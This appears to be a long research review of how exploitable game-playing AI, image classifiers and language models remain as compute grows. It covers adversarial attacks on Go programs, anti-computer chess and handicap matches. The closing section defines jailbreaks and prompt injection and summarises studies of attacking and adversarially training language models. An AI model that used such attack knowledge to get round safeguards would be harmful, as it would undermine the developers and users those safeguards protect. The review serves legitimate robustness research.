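Go networks have no trouble with small rings of stones. In *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, a LessWrong discussion, Wu points out that a few layers are enough to cover the stones around a one-point eye. These shapes are also extremely common, and the network has to recognise them to count eyes.

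Wu estimates that the faulty rule works on more than 99.9% of the data from natural games. Even when a large ring appears, it is often safe for other reasons, so counting its liberties twice does no harm. A correct rule would be harder to learn and would use more of the network's capacity. Wu's explanation therefore depends as much on the data as on the convolutions, because the network's design makes the shortcut easy to find and the training games rarely penalise it.

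This explanation is still a hypothesis. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, which studies Leela Zero, asks whether anyone can find a liberty-counting mechanism that explains the attack. Wu offered his account in reply and considered it more likely than not to be roughly right.

Tseng and colleagues attribute more of the problem to self-play. A program has little incentive to explore when its only opponent is equally strong and judges positions the same way. Both copies can learn a way of judging groups that works well enough against each other but fails on rings.

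It is also possible that any deep network would learn some shortcut like this, whatever its design and whoever played its training games.

### Removing the convolutions

The researchers who attacked KataGo first tried convolutional networks with larger kernels, which let each layer look further across the board, but this did not reduce the weakness. It was a weak test of whether architecture causes the blind spot, because a larger kernel may still favour local rules. The networks were also trained on KataGo's old self-play games, so their training data contained as few rings of stones as KataGo's.

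Tseng and colleagues then replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, a type of network in which every point on the board can draw on information from every other point in a single layer, through a mechanism called attention. Otherwise, their training method was similar to KataGo's. Their program learned only from games against itself, whereas earlier transformer programs had learned from the games of people or convolutional programs and might have picked up the same blind spots from them.

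The network had 16 layers and trained for 563 GPU-days, less than 3% of the compute used to train the 2022 KataGo network. It was slower to train than a convolutional network and weaker for the same compute per move. With more search, however, it was very strong. *Vision transformer* estimates its rating at 32,768 visits as 3,877, comparable to the best professionals, and at 65,536 visits it won two of three games against professionals.

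Without further training, the original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. This is close to the 3.5% it had won against ELF OpenGo, although the transformer was below top professional strength with so little search. After another 409 GPU-days of training, the adversary won 78% of games against the transformer at 65,536 visits.

The attack looked slightly different from those on KataGo. In one typical game, the adversary claimed space in the centre on move 17 and had built its inner group by move 49. The transformer surrounded that group, completing the ring on move 248, and captured it seven moves later. The adversary then started a second group in the emptied space. By move 283 the transformer could no longer save the ring, and the adversary captured it on move 335.

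Pelrine, the amateur who had beaten KataGo, also beat the transformer at 65,536 visits without computer help. He made sure his groups around the ring had plenty of liberties, so the transformer would have had to detect the danger long before the capture to have any chance of saving the ring.

The transformer misjudged rings even on 11×11 boards, where information has much less distance to travel. The main problem is therefore less likely to be moving information across the board.

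These results show that a program can have the cyclic weakness without convolutions, though convolutions might still make it worse. Tseng and colleagues also leave open whether a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would remove the weakness. Depth could matter because attention connects distant points but does not itself identify which stones belong to the same group. If the network identifies groups by passing information from stone to stone over several layers, it could count liberties twice in the same way as a convolutional network.

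The experiment is weaker evidence of how much compute it takes to attack a transformer. The adversary's extra training took 409 GPU-days, or 73% of the GPU-days used to train the transformer, a much larger share than in the attacks on KataGo. Including the original adversary's training raises the share to 467%. But these shares are high mainly because the transformer had so little training, so they do not suggest that transformers are especially hard to attack.

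### A hybrid that learned from human games

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025; this Wu is not KataGo's creator) compares a hybrid of seven convolutional and three transformer blocks with a network of ten convolutional blocks. The hybrid's blocks are arranged so that it alternates between local and long-range processing. Both networks learned from the same million games between strong human players on an online server.

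The test on rings used 24 openings from the cyclic adversary's games against KataGo, each with a ring already on the board. Each network played the adversary 30 times from each opening. The convolutional network lost 70% of its 720 games, while the hybrid lost 24%.

The researchers also had both networks predict who would own the points in question at the end of the game, from 1 for Black to −1 for White. The mean squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the hybrid. Always predicting 0, meaning undecided, would give an error of 1. The hybrid therefore mostly avoided confident errors about rings, but its predictions were on average no better than that baseline.

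The long-range connections also helped with ladders, where the result can depend on a stone on the far side of the board. Ju and colleagues froze each network and trained a small extra output to predict whether the chased group would escape. On a set of ladders in which half the groups escaped, this output was right 59% of the time with the convolutional network and 80% with the hybrid.

Both networks trained on the same games, so the difference in design probably explains much of the improvement. The hybrid was also a somewhat stronger player overall, which may have helped. However, Ju and colleagues used an adversary trained against KataGo and did not train a new one against the hybrid. KataGo's resistance to the original adversary ended when researchers trained that adversary further. The hybrid's 24% is therefore a lower bound on how often a new adversary could beat it.

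The convolutional network had never played against itself in training, yet it misjudged rings badly. This is evidence against the idea that the weakness comes specifically from self-play. The weakness could still come from having too few rings in the training games, because Wu says rings are too rare in professional games to provide enough natural examples. However, the ten-block network, trained on human games, is much weaker than KataGo, so it may have lost some games for other reasons.

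The table sets these networks beside the original KataGo. Only the last two results are directly comparable.

| Network | Design | Training games | Losses to a cyclic adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Convolutional | Self-play | 97% at 4,096 visits |
| Tseng and colleagues' program | Transformer | Self-play | 78% at 65,536 visits, after the adversary trained against it |
| Ju and colleagues' baseline | Convolutional | Human games | 70%, starting from rings |
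| Ju and colleagues' hybrid | Mixed | Human games | 24%, starting from rings |

### Rare exceptions in the training data

The gift attack is a separate test of whether architecture causes the blind spots, because it doesn't involve rings or long distances. KataGo fails to account for superko forbidding a recapture two or three moves later, even though the sequence takes place in one small area, where a convolutional network should do well.

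The network does not account for superko in these positions, even though one of its inputs marks moves that the rule forbids. The input is of limited help because the recapture becomes illegal only after the adversary has taken KataGo's two stones. When KataGo chooses whether to give them up, the input does not yet mark the recapture, so the network has to predict the ban.

Training gives the network little reason to account for superko, which matters so rarely that the network can ignore it and still be right nearly every time, as with rings. The gift attack is therefore good evidence that rare exceptions cause blind spots even when the network's design suits the problem well.

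If the blind spots come from the training data, training on more varied positions should help. KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* describes a network that trained for several months on 9×9 games from diverse starting positions, with three graphics cards generating the games. It became much stronger on that board than KataGo's main networks. Some of the gain must have come from specialising in one board size, and playing strength is not the same as exploitability, so this is only indirect evidence that varied training reduces blind spots.

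A member of the Go forum suggested toroidal Go, in which opposite edges of the board join, as another source of varied positions. Rings are more common there, so KataGo could learn about them from ordinary play without anyone writing positions by hand.

But new cyclic attacks still beat the program that Tseng and colleagues had trained heavily against earlier ones, so a shortage of rings in the training data cannot be the whole explanation. That shortage explains why networks start out with the weakness, but not why they learn so little from each example once they have plenty.

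Wu's account also suggests how extra compute might help. If a network uses the shortcut because the correct rule would take up too much capacity, a larger network might learn the correct rule. No Go experiment has tested this by varying only the size of the network and attacking each version.

### What Nim adds

Perfect play in Nim, the game of removing tokens from heaps, follows a short rule, yet networks struggle to learn it. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained a program on Nim with the same general method as AlphaZero. The program could learn to play well only with fewer than ten heaps, although they had expected such a method to handle more than 50. Adjusting the training settings made little difference.

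The difficulty is parity, which is whether a number is odd or even. If every heap has at most one token, the player to move wins exactly when the number of tokens is odd, so someone who can see every heap except one knows nothing about who is winning. This leaves a network without a rough estimate that it can gradually improve, as it can in Go, where most of the board usually gives a fair idea of the result.

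Self-play makes this worse. On large boards, the policy output suggests moves and the value output evaluates positions no better than chance. The search relies on both outputs, so its results are poor training data for the next version of the network. According to Zhou and Riis, even a modest share of wrong labels can reduce a network to guessing parity at random once there are enough digits.

They conclude that the problem comes from limits on what ordinary networks can easily learn, and not only from noisy or unsuitable data. This supports the view that deep learning in general is at fault, but parity is an extreme case. KataGo learned to beat each cyclic attack fairly quickly once it had examples, so rings are much easier for a network to learn than parity.

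Riis's later work shows that a network's input can greatly affect what it learns. In an experiment described on Queen Mary University of London's *NIM* page, a network given only the current position stayed near chance, while one also given the previous position could learn a local rule.

The previous position helps because a perfect player always leaves heaps whose binary sizes combine to zero under exclusive-or, such as 3, 5 and 6. If the opponent reduces the 6 (110) to 3 (011), the first and last binary digits change. The player then only has to find a heap in which changing the same two digits is a legal move. Removing the whole heap of 5 (101) does this and leaves two equal heaps of 3. The network no longer needs to combine all the heaps.

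More training had not solved the problem for the Nim network, but one extra input made it much easier. KataGo's superko input did not have the same effect, probably because the extra input in Nim matters on almost every move, while superko matters in very few games of Go.

### KataGo's transformers in 2026

KataGo has since moved to transformers. On 29 July 2026, its developers announced version 1.17.0, the first official release to support them, on the KataGo training site and described the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. The first transformers joined the main training run on 25 August, and self-play began switching to them soon afterwards. A transformer is now the highest-rated network on the site. On 15 September, the developers said that training problems were probably still holding the transformers back.

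Nobody seems to have published a test of these networks on cyclic positions. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights after adopting the strongest of these networks, but it gives no figures and does not mention cyclic positions.

These networks may not show whether a much deeper transformer would help. If the top network's name follows KataGo's usual convention, it has 11 blocks, each with 768 channels (values stored for every point on the board). Tseng and colleagues' transformer had 16 layers with 384 channels, so the new one is wider but apparently not deeper. However, a block may contain more than one layer.

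If a transformer resisted cyclic attacks, it would also be hard to tell whether its architecture or its training data was responsible. KataGo's training already includes ring positions, and convolutional networks generated nearly all of the run's games. To measure the architecture's effect, researchers would need to train a convolutional network and a transformer on the same games, then train a new adversary against each.

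## Chess: anti-computer play and its decline

Chess has the longest record of people exploiting game programs, and over time the exploits stopped working. In the 1980s and 1990s, strong players often beat chess programs ("engines") by steering games towards positions that engines misjudged. The last known human win against a top engine under normal tournament conditions came in November 2005. The evidence that exploitability is shrinking towards nothing is mostly that people lose, but people were also losing to Go programs before a trained adversary found the cyclic attack.

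### Weaknesses of early engines

Early engines searched moves and replies to a limited depth, measured in plies (turns by either player). At the end of each line, a hand-written formula scored the position, mainly by adding up the pieces and adjusting for factors such as king safety. The engine then worked backwards, assuming both players would choose their best moves.

To save time, engines used alpha-beta pruning, which skips moves that cannot affect the result. Suppose one move leads to an equal position, and the first reply to a second move costs the engine a knight. The second move is already worse, so the engine does not need to examine other replies to it.

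Limited search depth caused the horizon effect, which the computer scientist Hans Berliner named in 1973. Suppose an engine searches six plies, and its opponent can capture a trapped bishop on the sixth. If the engine first offers a pawn and the opponent takes it, the bishop falls on the eighth ply, outside the search. The engine scores this as losing a pawn instead of a bishop, so it offers the pawn. It may do the same on its next turn and give away several pawns before losing the bishop anyway.

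Programmers reduced the problem with quiescence search, which follows a line beyond the normal depth while captures or other sharp moves are available. This does little against slow plans, because a plan that takes 15 quiet moves pays off about 30 plies later and no move before then triggers a deeper search.

Players therefore aimed for closed positions, in which opposing pawns block each other and the pieces have little to attack. They also used fortresses, defensive set-ups that the opponent cannot break even with many extra pieces. A formula that counts pieces still shows a large advantage for the attacker.

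Another method was to play unusual early moves that took the engine out of its opening book, its stored list of good first moves. This worked less well because unusual moves are often bad. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, tried it against IBM's Deep Blue in 1997 and later complained that his anti-computer chess had also been "anti-Kasparov chess".

### Kasparov against X3D Fritz

The third game of Kasparov's match against X3D Fritz, in November 2003, shows how badly a strong engine could play in a closed position. Chess players name squares by column (a to h, from White's left) and row (1 to 8, from White's side). Kasparov, playing White, began closing the position on move 6. By move 12, his pawns on e3, d4, c5 and b6 stood directly in front of Black's on e4, d5, c6 and b7, so none of the eight could advance.

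White had more space on the left, where Black could not defend the pawn on a5 for long. Black's only good plan was to advance the pawns on the right and attack. The Washington Times (2003) compares the game with one from 1948 in which Paul Keres, playing Black in almost the same position, pushed a pawn on the right at move 12 and eventually won.

Fritz instead moved a bishop to d6 on move 14, setting a trap for White's queen. Kasparov avoided it, and Fritz moved the bishop back. Kasparov took the a5 pawn on move 16, then spent several moves denying Black any tactical chances. From moves 23 to 26, he moved his king to the left, behind his own advanced pawns. He then pushed his a-pawn to a6, which broke up Black's defences on that side.

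Karsten Mueller, who annotated the game, notes that Fritz never moved its f-pawn, although advancing it was the right plan for much of the game. He wonders whether the programmers had discouraged moves that weaken the king. If so, a rule that is right in most positions kept Fritz from the only good plan in this one, much as KataGo's supposed shortcut for counting liberties fails on rings.

Fritz's operators resigned after move 45, when Black could no longer stop White's b-pawn. According to ChessBase, a chess software company, the engine still rated White's advantage at only about a pawn and a half.

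In 2008, the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, then the top engine, in a game with three minutes per player. Copeland's *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess* describes how Nakamura blocked the position and then gave up both rooks for less valuable pieces. A player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Rybka rated its position as winning, so it made a bad pawn move to avoid the draw, and Nakamura won after 271 moves.

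Copeland recalls that masters on the same chess server found such methods by trial and error, because the engine repeated its strategic mistakes. This was much like training an adversary against a fixed victim, except that people did the learning.

### The decline in match results

In 1985, Kasparov played 32 chess computers at the same time and won every game. At the annual Aegon tournaments in The Hague, where equal numbers of people and programs played each other, people won 84 points to 60 in 1992. The sides tied in 1994, and in 1996 the programs won 162½ to 137½.

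Top players held out for about another decade:

| Date | Human players | Programs | Score (humans–programs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Kasparov | Deep Blue | 4–2 |
| 1997 | Kasparov | Deep Blue | 2½–3½ |
| 2002 | Kramnik | Deep Fritz | 4–4 |
| January 2003 | Kasparov | Deep Junior | 3–3 |
| November 2003 | Kasparov | X3D Fritz | 2–2 |
| 2004 | Ponomariov, Topalov, Karjakin | Hydra, Deep Junior, Fritz | 3½–8½ |
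| 2005 | Adams | Hydra | ½–5½ |
| November 2005 | Khalifman, Ponomariov, Kasimdzhanov | Hydra, Junior, Fritz | 4–8 |
| 2006 | Kramnik | Deep Fritz | 2–4 |

In the 1997 match, IBM's team could change Deep Blue between games and said it did so to fix weaknesses that had shown up. In 2002, the developers froze Deep Fritz in advance and gave Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, a copy to practise with for several months. These conditions were much closer to an attack on a fixed victim than those of 1997, and Kramnik won two games by slowly building advantages that the engine's search did not detect.

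Kramnik also had a copy before the 2006 match, though for only about six weeks, and the final version had an updated opening book. He played the first five games in the anti-computer style, drawing four and losing the other when he overlooked a checkmate in one move. He needed a win in the last game, so he chose a sharper opening, and he lost badly. Human error explains part of the result, and his method still seems to have been good enough for draws.

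### Matches with a handicap

After 2006, the interesting matches were those where the engine started at a disadvantage. At first, people could win if the handicap was large enough. In 2020, for example, grandmaster David Smerdon beat the engine Komodo 5–1 when it played without one of its knights.

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that uses a neural network and the same kind of search as KataGo, has since done much better. The project's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports two matches in which the engine played without a knight. David Navara beat it 7–3 in March 2024. In December, Awonder Liang, a grandmaster with almost the same rating, lost to it 4½–9½.

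The main change between those matches was that Leela's developers replaced the ordinary network with one trained for handicap games. Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that the specialised network also beat grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman in an unofficial match, with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses. As in Go, training on the relevant positions made a large difference.

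More time helps people considerably. In January 2025, Joel Benjamin played Leela with an hour per player plus 30 seconds a move, again with an extra knight. He led 4–3 with one game left, according to a message quoted in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025). But in blitz, Nakamura lost to Leela 14–2 with an extra knight and 9½–4½ with an extra rook (Kaufman, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*).

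Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 slow games in which Leela started without a rook. Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 against players with an average rating of 2166, well below grandmaster level. From these results, the project estimates that Leela would be evenly matched with an international master (the title below grandmaster) when giving up a rook, and with a strong grandmaster when giving up a knight.

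Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, was the only entrant to finish with a winning score in a blitz challenge that began with Leela giving up its queen for a knight. He won 20–14, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

Like Shin Jin-seo's two-stone match against KataGo, these matches measure how much better engines are than people, not how exploitable they are. The handicap programs had played over a million games by December 2025, but players who start with a large material advantage have little reason to look for mistakes peculiar to an engine, because they can usually do better by trading pieces until that advantage decides the game.

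Some people look for repeatable wins against the chess program Leela. *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy*, an article on the chess site Lichess, describes beating it with an old opening line. This was possible partly because the version that starts without a knight follows standard opening theory, while the versions that start without a queen or rook avoid it.

### What engines still misjudge in 2026

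No known human method beats a top engine from the normal starting position under tournament conditions. The Stockfish project, which develops the leading engine, says version 18 is stronger than any human even on old hardware. On the fastest machines, it can search over 500 million positions a second. *PAWN* (2026) gives version 18 a rating of 3692, compared with 2747 for the original version. Those ratings imply that the original would score about 0.4 points on average in 100 games against version 18. Version 19 followed in 2026, and the project reports a gain of up to 44 rating points.

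Long after people had stopped beating chess engines, the engines still misjudged some fortresses. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a game in which Leela escaped from a lost position by building a fortress. After searching 11 billion positions, Stockfish evaluated the drawn position as seven points in its favor. For more than 100 moves, its evaluation stayed above three points, which normally means a better than 99% chance of winning.

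*Diversifying AI* (2023) tested Stockfish on artificial positions of this kind. In one, White has only a king and four pawns, while Black's pieces include a queen, two rooks and a bishop. The queen and rooks are stuck behind locked pawns, so the position is a draw, but Stockfish did not evaluate it as one.

Stockfish's developers have continued to work on such problems. According to its notes, version 18 evaluates fortresses and detects stalemates significantly better than before, and fixes a very rare error in detecting repeated positions. Version 19 dropped a small second network that had performed badly in some positions.

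### Why the old methods stopped working

Deeper search made the horizon effect harder to exploit, because a player had to hide the danger further ahead. Faster computers were only part of the reason. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second in 1997. In 2009, an engine on a mobile phone examined fewer than 20,000 a second, yet it won a tournament in Buenos Aires with 9 wins and a draw, and played at a higher level than Deep Blue had.

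The phone needed about ten thousand times fewer positions because its software was better. Engines now searched more selectively, for example by examining unpromising moves less deeply, and their hand-written evaluation formulas had improved. As in poker, how much compute was "enough" depended heavily on the algorithm.

Arimaa is a chess-like game designed after Deep Blue's victory to be difficult for this kind of search, partly by allowing up to four steps per turn. People stayed ahead of programs until 2015, when they lost to one written by David Wu, who later created KataGo.

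Top players stopped winning against engines before neural evaluation arrived, so neural evaluation does not explain the change. AlphaZero beat Stockfish in the late 2010s, and Stockfish adopted a neural network in 2020. The network, called an NNUE, takes little compute to update when a piece moves, so the engine can use it in a fast alpha-beta search. Stockfish removed the last of its hand-written evaluation in version 16.1.

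The new evaluation may have removed remaining weaknesses in closed positions. Version 18's training used more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela, far more than any person could use to write a formula. But nobody seems to have tested old and new engines with the same anti-computer methods, so how much each improvement contributed is unclear.

Patches fixed particular openings and bugs, but they probably mattered less than general improvements, because the old methods stopped working against several engines from different developers at about the same time. People also stopped testing the engines as seriously. There has been no major match between humans and engines without a handicap since 2006, so the absence of human wins since then is weak evidence of further improvement.

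### No trained adversary

Chess engines may have weaknesses that nobody has discovered, as KataGo did before the cyclic attack. Nobody seems to have published a trained adversary against Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero. In the closest experiment, Timbers and colleagues trained an adversary against an AlphaZero-style chess agent much weaker than either engine, but the adversary stalled because it had no wins to learn from.

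A new attempt could avoid this problem by gradually increasing the engine's search during training, as the attack on KataGo did. Engines have lost the weaknesses people knew how to use, but until somebody tries this, the chess record won't show how exploitable they are.

### Contradictory evaluations

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) provide better evidence that chess engines still make large mistakes. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, they looked for pairs of positions that must have the same value but that an engine evaluated differently. At least one evaluation in such a pair must be wrong, even if no human can tell which.

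The researchers tested Leela Chess Zero with 400 positions searched per evaluation, which is enough for superhuman play. Leela rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Most of the test positions came from a database of real games. For the rotation and reflection test, the researchers generated positions without pawns, because rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change a position's value if there are no pawns and no castling.

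| Change that should not affect the evaluation | Positions tested | Differences above 0.25 | Differences above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting the board | 200,000 | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing Leela's recommended move | 400,000 | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

The errors are rare but can be severe. In a position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a rook move and gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%, because White could now force checkmate.

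More search made contradictions rarer, but slowly. With eight times as much search, contradictions fell by a factor of between 3 and 6.6, or about 1.4 to 1.9 per doubling. The decline was almost a straight line on logarithmic scales. If that trend continued, making contradictions a thousand times rarer would take between 2,000 and 480,000 times as much search.

This pattern fits the shrinking-debt view because the error rate shows no sign of levelling off. But the rate was measured on positions that nobody chose for their difficulty. When Fluri and colleagues replaced random sampling with a genetic algorithm that repeatedly altered positions to make the contradictions worse, they found up to nine times as many of the larger failures. The algorithm found fewer small discrepancies than random sampling did, so the average size of an error is a poor guide to what a targeted search can find.

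Stockfish also failed every kind of test, both with its neural network and with its older hand-written formula, so contradictory evaluations are not limited to neural networks. The sizes of the two engines' errors cannot be compared directly, because their scores mean different things.

These tests do not show that an opponent could exploit the errors. An attacker would have to reach one of these positions against an engine playing to win, and the pawnless ones rarely occur in master games. Leela would also usually search far more than 400 positions in a serious match. The results are more like those for Go positions altered by one or two stones than like the cyclic attack.

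### How chess differs from Go

Chess is easier to search than Go. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, compared with roughly 250 in Go, so there are about 1.5 million possible four-ply sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. Stockfish can also examine hundreds of millions of positions a second, while KataGo needs over an hour to examine ten million.

Stockfish's search also depends less on a network's initial estimate of a move. KataGo's search can leave a refutation almost unexamined because the network gives it a very low probability. Stockfish's alpha-beta search may examine an unpromising move less deeply, but it does not need a network to select the move first. Leela Chess Zero uses Monte Carlo tree search, as KataGo does, so it seems more likely than Stockfish to miss refutations in this way.

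Go games are longer than chess games, which gives an attacker more moves in which to hide a threat. Kasparov's win over Fritz took 89 moves, counting each side's moves separately, and Black was in trouble for most of them. In the Go game that Pelrine analysed, the adversary's preparation began more than a hundred moves before KataGo's last chance to save its ring.

The Go adversary seems to have learned its own way to exploit the horizon effect. Wang and colleagues report in their appendix that its early wins usually relied on captures only a few moves away. Later in training, the captures were more moves away, and the adversary began to beat versions of KataGo that searched more.

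Chess also becomes simpler as players exchange pieces. Researchers have calculated perfect play for every position with seven or fewer pieces, and engines can look up the answers. These solutions are exact, whereas Cepheus's solution to limit hold'em is only very close to exact. In Go, the board fills up instead, and large groups can still live or die late in the game.

Finally, draws make chess more forgiving than Go. Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, an engine that can always hold a draw has an exploitability of zero, even if it misses many wins. In a drawn position, an opponent can gain only from a mistake large enough to lose the game. In Go with a 6.5-point bonus for White, every game has a winner, so a one-point mistake can lose the game.

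When an opponent uses a fortress to escape from a lost position, the engine misses a win but still gets a draw, the result that perfect play would guarantee from the starting position. An engine's weakness against fortresses makes it exploitable only if it leads to a loss, as it did when Rybka opened a blocked position to avoid a draw.

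## Language models and image classifiers: robustness as compute grows

Outside games, more compute has made AI systems harder to attack, but unevenly. Larger models are not reliably more robust. Adversarial training helps a lot against attacks similar to the ones in training, and longer reasoning helps when the rules are clear. Attackers also benefit from compute, and a study that directly compared attackers and defenders found that attackers gained more at every model size tested.

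An attack on an image classifier makes it mislabel a picture. Language models face two main kinds of attack. A jailbreak gets a model to help with something its developer forbids. A prompt injection hides instructions in material, such as a web page, that the model reads while working for someone other than the attacker. As in Go, nobody can calculate a best response to these systems, so an attack's success rate gives only a lower bound on how vulnerable they are.

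### Three measures of robustness

Studies of robustness report three different quantities:

- how often fixed attacks succeed, meaning attacks that researchers chose before they saw the defence
- how often adaptive attacks succeed, meaning attacks that somebody developed against the defended system
- how much each success costs the attacker in compute, money or working time

An adversary's win rate and the compute needed to train it can change independently. After KataGo was trained on cyclic positions, the original adversary stopped winning, but a new one that took more compute to train still won most games. Testing only the original adversary would have suggested that the problem was solved, and the new adversary's win rate alone would not have shown that KataGo had become harder to exploit.

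Results on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers, show that fixed tests can overstate a defence's robustness. The leaderboard runs a standard set of four attacks, AutoAttack, which calculates a new alteration for every picture but does not adapt its methods to the defence. It also records the result of any stronger test. One classifier labelled 75.28% of attacked pictures correctly under AutoAttack, which would have put it first. A test tailored to its defence lowered that to 73.10%, so it ranks second. Another classifier's score fell from 71.28% to 64.20%. For most of the leading classifiers that rely on adversarial training alone, the two scores are the same or nearly the same, which suggests that their robustness is real.

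### Image classifiers and a projected ceiling

The leaderboard's best-known test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as horses and ships. The attacker may change each colour value by at most 8/255 of its range, about 3%. An ordinary classifier labels about 95% of unaltered pictures correctly and none of the attacked ones. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 44% in 2018, 66% in 2020, 71% in 2023 and almost 74% in 2024.

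The 2024 record belongs to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial pictures, then fitted formulas that predict robustness from compute. With perfect artificial pictures, one of these formulas reduces to

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

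where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. The loss measures errors on both ordinary and attacked pictures. Larger networks and more data shrink the first two terms, but E remains however much compute the developer uses.

The fitted curve levels off at about 90% accuracy under attack. Getting close to that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best AI chips of the time. The largest training runs used a little over 10^21 operations, so the projection extends far beyond the data and the exact ceiling is very uncertain. There is stronger evidence that accuracy under attack improves slowly as compute grows.

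Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that the test was partly responsible for the ceiling. Three members of the team tried to label the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best network had misclassified. If people are assumed to label the other 7,371 correctly, average human accuracy on all 10,000 was 90.46%, close to the projected ceiling. The team classified 727 of the pictures as invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or made it look convincingly like something else.

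Without the invalid pictures, the estimate for people rises to 96.46% and the network's accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. The gap between them stays at about 17 percentage points. Invalid pictures can therefore explain why the ceiling is below 100%, but not why the network does so much worse than people. (The comparison favours people somewhat, since the attacks targeted the network and not human vision.)

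Some of the 2024 improvement came from using compute more efficiently. A network less than a third the size of the previous record-holder did about one percentage point better with the same training compute, because its smaller size let it train on more images.

The record of 73.71% still stood in April 2026. This fits the prediction of slow progress, although researchers may also have lost interest in such a small benchmark. Results on larger photographs show that scale can still help. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes AdvXL, a project that trained a network with about a billion parameters on about five billion examples. The network reached 71% accuracy under attack on the photograph collection ImageNet, more than 10 points above earlier work, though the attacker could change each pixel value by only half as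 much as in the CIFAR-10 test.

Zaremba and colleagues also quote the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, who said in 2024 that his field "wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere". That understates the progress on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under attack rose from zero to 74%. But a classifier that mislabels a quarter of attacked pictures is still easy to exploit, because an attacker can usually choose which picture to use.

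### Model size and adversarial training in language models

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) is the most systematic study of language models. The team included Tom Tseng and Adam Gleave, who had also worked on the KataGo attacks. They tested two model families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, ranging from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Most of the tasks were classification, such as recognising spam or judging whether a film review was positive, because even the smallest models could do most of these well. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the model had answered correctly beforehand.

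Without any defence, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, the strongest attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On a task comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference. Giving the attacker more compute raised the success rate smoothly in every case.

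Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers against the strongest attack. In each round, they ran the attack against the current model on 200 new examples, added the results to a pool, and trained on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size.

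This defence took very little compute. On the spam task, an attack that used a millionth of a model's original training compute on each message succeeded about half the time. After adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of the original training compute, about as much as attacking ten messages, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

As both sides use more compute, the attacker needs less relative to the defender, which is the opposite of what the shrinking-debt view predicts. Howe and colleagues measured how much compute an attacker needed to succeed 2% of the time after different amounts of adversarial training. On logarithmic scales, the slope of attack compute against adversarial training compute was below 1 for every model size. If the slope were 0.5, for example, a hundredfold increase in adversarial training would only increase the attack compute needed tenfold,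 so the ratio of attack compute to defence compute would fall to a tenth of its earlier value.

For the same compute spent on adversarial training, larger models took more compute to attack successfully. If this trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would eventually take more compute than defending it. Howe and colleagues present this as a possibility, since none of the models they tested had reached that point.

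Part of the advantage of larger models is that they take more compute to run. The attacker has to run the model on every attempt, so attacking a model ten times as large takes more compute even if it is just as easy to fool. When Howe and colleagues counted attempts instead of compute, larger Pythia models were still harder to attack, but attacks on Qwen2.5 models of different sizes needed similar numbers of attempts. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measured attack compute alongside success rates for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and likewise found that attacks on larger models took more compute without a matching gain in robustness.

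These figures also differ from the attacker's compute shares in Go. Howe and colleagues counted only adversarial training as the defender's compute and left out the far larger original training run. Their attacker also had to start again for each message, whereas a Go adversary can reuse the same strategy across games. An attack that worked on many messages would spread its compute over all of them.

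The defence carried over to some new attacks. Models trained against the strongest attack also resisted a weaker one that was not in their training. When the researchers moved the attacker's text slightly earlier in the message, larger models kept most of their robustness and smaller ones kept less. When they moved it to the beginning, no model reliably resisted it. A person would regard all three placements as the same attack, much as Go players regard the different ring attacks as one trick.

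The attack used in training also mattered. Training against a much weaker attack gave small models some protection from the strongest one, but gave larger models little.

### Longer reasoning as a defence

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Letting them write more is the closest counterpart in language models to giving a Go program more visits. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested this approach against attacks on o1-preview and o1-mini, the company's first reasoning models, without training either model to resist those attacks.

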